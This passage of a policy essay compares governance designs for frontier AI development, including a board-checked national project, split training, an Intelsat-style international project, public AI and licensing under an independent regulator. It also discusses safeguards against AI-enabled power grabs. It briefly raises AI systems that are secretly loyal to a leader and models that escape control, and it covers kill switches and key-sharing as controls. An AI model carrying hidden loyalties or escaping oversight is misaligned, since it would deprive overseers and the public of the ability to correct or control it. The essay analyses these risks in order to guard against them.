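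The board would judge only whether a model was technically safe, not what the government did with it. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the danger of concentrated power largely outside the paper's scope, but wants the project to plan for a coup by its own staff. Stopping one might require an emergency shutdown or the army. That plan would be of little use against a president, who commands the army. A model that reliably obeyed the president could pass every checkpoint, so this design guards against accidents much better than against abuse.

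An honest board might also have to withhold approval for a long time. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet write a full safety case for models far more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely. A government that had founded the project to beat China would be tempted to replace the board with one more willing to give approval.

### One body trains, many companies sell

Another way to limit a central project is to give it only a few tasks. In the split design, one body may only pre-train models (the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data), test them for catastrophic dangers, and do the further training those two jobs require, including making AI agents that help with its research. More than five companies then adapt its models, build products, sell access, and check that each product is safe for its purpose.

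No Western company could race to train a larger base model, but customers could still choose between suppliers. The central body couldn't charge monopoly prices or favour its own products. Forethought has suggested similar limits for any single project, such as restricting its right to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians.

The central body would still have every new model before anyone else, along with the automated researchers that help build the next one. Its monitors would need to understand what those researchers were doing, and nobody has shown that outsiders could enforce such narrow limits on an organisation this capable.

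The two kinds of work have also become harder to separate. Much recent progress has come from teaching models to reason and use tools after the first stage of training, so a company could turn a fairly harmless base model into a dangerous agent. To prevent that, the central body or a regulator would have to approve some of the companies' work too, and its power would grow with the amount of work that needed its approval.

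### An AI version of Intelsat

In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat to own and run a global network of communications satellites. The United States was far enough ahead to build the network alone. It brought in partners largely to win over developing countries during the Cold War, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

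The United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5 percent, so it had to persuade some of its European partners. The network reached every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The members had quickly accepted American terms on the condition that they could renegotiate later, and from 1973 the new terms capped the American vote at 40 percent.

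Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this to AI. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* sets the initial limit for outside training at 10²⁷ calculations, ten times the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Non-members that kept to the limit would get a share of the profits and access to some models. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade with members.

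The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and the other founders 15 percent between them. Countries that kept to the rules would share 10 percent, and new members could buy the remaining 23 percent. Companies could buy shares but not vote. The United States could settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, publishing its weights or setting the rules it follows, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders.

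The requirement for six founders is probably the stronger limit. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and those non-voting shares were not counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent. It could then reach two-thirds by itself, but it would still have to persuade five other founders.

The founders would also have physical means of enforcing the rules. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt the model's weights so that unlocking them would take at least six founders. Forethought suggests doing this with Shamir's secret sharing. With two people, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person gets one point on the line. One point gives no information about the secret,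 because a line through it can cross the axis at any height, but two points fix the line. To require six people, the project would use a curve that takes six points to fix.

However, running a model requires unlocking it, so this method protects a stored copy much better than one already running in an American data centre. The kill switches are meant to cover that case, but Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept them. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

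The proposal's author has also become more hesitant about an international project, and now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only moderately and that ordinary commercial incentives will make models safe. A reader in the forum discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that a project with so many members might be unable to stop the technology from spreading outside it, and that this alone could make the project undesirable.

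### Public AI alongside the companies

In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) argue that the government should build its own AI while private companies continue to build theirs. The government would own data centres, collect data and train models. It would also regulate the companies somewhat like railways or electricity suppliers, for example by making cloud providers serve all customers on equal terms. A government with its own models would depend less on any contractor, and its specialists could judge what companies were selling. They could also study dangerous abilities without asking a company for access.

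In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Glenn Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure, doubts that the government could do this. Lockwood argues that the state can't simply hire the necessary experts, because companies offer far more money and often a better place to do ambitious work. Lockwood calls competing with the largest companies on frontier models "not tractable" and would rather extend existing partnerships, since the Department of Energy already gets its supercomputers through contractors. The Harvard Ash Center recommends recruiting and training technical staff across government. That could produce enough people to evaluate models, but it seems much less likely to produce enough people who can build the best ones.

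Lockwood also asked when a major technology company had ever withheld a critical product over a political disagreement with the government. Anthropic's refusal in 2026 to drop its two limits is a partial answer, although the company kept offering Claude on the old terms.

The closest American project so far is the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Department of Energy to speed up science with AI. Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it across 278 projects by July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). DeepTech's *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段，能源部牵头打造“创世纪”开放科学大模型* (2026) reports that the department also plans to work with companies, universities and national laboratories to develop open-weight models for scientists.

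OpenAI alone expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, ten times the Genesis commitment. The programme also depends on private AI companies. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the contributors. Public AI on this scale could give hospitals and researchers a decent alternative to private AI, but it wouldn't give the government its own frontier model.

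### Licensed companies under an independent regulator

The last design leaves frontier development with several companies but requires each to get a licence before it trains, uses or releases a model above a certain level of capability. Congress would define what counts as safe and create a commission to apply the definition. A company could challenge the commission's decisions in court, and legislators could question the commissioners or change the law. The commission would not own shares in AI companies or have a duty to promote the industry.

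The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is the obvious template for an AI regulator. It has five commissioners and nearly 3,000 staff, who oversee 54 nuclear power plants. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a reactor's designers must show that a large-scale core meltdown should be expected less than once in 10,000 years. The United States has about 94 reactors, so if all of them just met that standard, the country should expect about one such accident a century. An AI company would struggle to give an equally precise estimate, because nobody knows how to calculate the chance that a new model will escape control. Commissioners would have to rely more on judgement, which would give companies more room to dispute their decisions.

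Lockwood objects that strict regulation would drive AI companies abroad because, unlike electricity suppliers, they don't have to be near their customers. But data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars are hard to move, and Congress could require a licence for any model sold in the United States, wherever the company trained it.

A regulator also needs somebody to check it. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) applies the constitutional separation of powers to the people, the state, businesses and the most influential AI systems. It would spread authority over several levels and institutions so that each of these four groups could check the others. Treating an AI system as a separate centre of power draws attention to decisions that no person is really making any more. It could also give a company an excuse to blame its model, so the law would still have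 to hold somebody responsible for what the model did.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Less racing? | Safer from theft? | Harder for leaders to abuse? | Political chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single project with limits | At home, but perhaps not with China | Probably, though a bigger target | Not much | Low without a crisis |
| Split training | For base models only | Only if companies never get the weights | Somewhat | Low |
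| International project | Among members | Uncertain | Yes, if the physical controls work | Very low without a crisis |
| Public AI | No | No, it adds another target | Somewhat | Good on a small scale |
| Licensed companies | Partly | If the licence requires strong security | Yes, if the regulator stays independent | Moderate |

These ratings are judgements, and those in the first column depend heavily on how each project uses its lead. Forethought's international project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that it could later afford to pause without losing its lead. This is risky because the nine governments might not go through with the pause. Licensing avoids that risk because companies that must all pass the same test don't fall behind by waiting for it, though each still wants to finish first.

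All the designs start from weak security. No major AI company can keep a sophisticated state from stealing its models, according to America First Policy Institute's *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. A single site is easier to guard than a project in nine countries, where spies would have more people to recruit. In the split design, companies could adapt a model on the central body's computers without receiving a copy. Licensing could bring government-grade security to several companies, but probably not to many.

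A limit guards better against abuse if it still works when the people in charge ignore it. A president could defy a board's vote, but could not unlock a stored model if five other governments withheld their parts of the key. Competing companies provide a weaker check of the same kind, because a president would have to win over or coerce several of them to monopolise advanced AI.

Physical limits are also the ones a powerful government is least likely to accept. The United States agreed to share control of Intelsat, but *Lit review of some international organisations* notes that the country stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which did not weight votes in its favour. Forethought's case for American membership rests on shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. The Netherlands, for example, has the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. These are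 real advantages, but Washington can already get most of them through trade deals.

Licensing has better prospects, even though the Trump administration rejected it in 2026. It doesn't require companies to merge or countries to sign a treaty. The public strongly supports independent safety standards, and American agencies already license reactors, drugs and aircraft. Congress could start by requiring licenses only for AI systems with any of a few dangerous abilities.

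### Safeguards that fit any design

Some protections would help whichever design a country chose. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* lists several that target the main ways AI could help someone seize power: the AI could be openly loyal to them, it could be secretly loyal to them, or they could have exclusive access to it.

Shared access addresses the last of these. If the president's staff can use a new model weeks before its release, congressional committees and the courts should have comparable access, with specialists to help them use it. Otherwise an agency could use AI to write thousands of pages of justification that its overseers would have to check by hand.

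If the rules for model behaviour were published, outsiders would know what a system should refuse to do. Most leading companies already publish such rules for their public models, but a classified version may follow different ones. The government could keep operational details secret and still publish the basic limits, such as a ban on helping anyone overthrow the constitution or cancel an election. Forethought also wants government systems to follow the law, not just their instructions. Researchers still have to work out which laws the systems should follow and how a model should act when lawyers disagree.

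Independent audits would check whether the systems followed these rules. Companies can't do this well, because government contracts often forbid them from recording how officials use a model. Forethought proposes that agencies log their own use of AI, preserve the logs as federal records and automatically send suspicious cases to a court or a congressional committee. An AI agent leaves more written evidence than a human official, so the audits could be unusually thorough. But the logs are only useful if the agency can't edit them, and auditors looking for a hidden loyalty in the model would also need access to its internals.

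Whistleblowers could report what the logs do not record. Federal law protects contractors who disclose "a substantial and specific danger" to the public, but such a danger is difficult to prove when experts disagree about the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests considering protection for anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. People in secret programmes would also need a clear right to talk to Congress.

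Forethought's draft treaty would forbid the project's AI from being loyal to any one person or country. Within a single government, AI would still have to obey commanders, because an army needs orders. A ban on personal loyalty would therefore have to mean that the system obeys an office within legal limits and stops obeying the officeholder when their term ends. For autonomous weapons, Forethought suggests limiting how much force one person can command and requiring several people to authorise some uses. Those limits are easier to test than loyalty, because an inspector can try giving an order with one approval missing.

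### One dangerous model under three designs

Suppose a new model can break into most of the software that hospitals, banks and power companies use. Somebody has to decide whether to release it, give it to defenders first, reserve it for intelligence agencies or withhold it from everyone. Anthropic faced a similar choice with Mythos, and gave defenders early access through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Mythos and AI enabled coups* calls the programme a useful precedent, but objects that a few private individuals decided who could have a strategically important tool.

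The decision can't wait long. If the best open-weight models are about four months behind, defenders have roughly that long before anyone can download a similar model, and six weeks of argument would use up about a third of that time.

In **the single project**, an engineer notices the ability during training and halts the run. The audit and risk teams get an explanation within the hour, and the board hears about it the same day. If four of the board's five members must approve, any two can stop staff from using the model or connecting it to the internet, so the board can contain it quickly. But once the board accepts that the model is under control, the president and other policymakers decide whether to use it to repair hospitals' software or to give spies a weapon. They could secretly choose the weapon and leave the software unrepaired.

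In the international project, deployment is a major decision, so it needs the approval of six founders. Any four can block it, and so can the United States alone. The most likely compromise is early access for defenders in all nine countries, because every founder has hospitals to protect, although nine governments may take weeks to agree. Secret use is a harder problem. The draft treaty leaves unclear whether lending the model to one member's spies counts as deployment. If it doesn't, it needs only a simple majority, which the United States has. Members promise not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of countries in good standing, but China would qualify only if it had stopped training frontier models without permission.

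A licensed company has to tell the regulator what it found about its model, and the regulator can license the model for defenders only, with a date for reconsidering wider release. The same conditions would apply to a rival that built a similar model a month later. If the company thinks the regulator has exaggerated the danger, it can ask a judge to examine the evidence, in private if necessary. Anthropic got no such hearing before it had to withdraw Fable 5.

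The regulator would have less reason than an intelligence agency to keep the flaws secret, because it would not use the model itself. But it would depend on the company to report promptly, so it would need on-site inspectors and authority over the company's internal use of the model. It would also need commissioners whom the president could not dismiss for an unwelcome decision, because otherwise the White House could decide who got the model.
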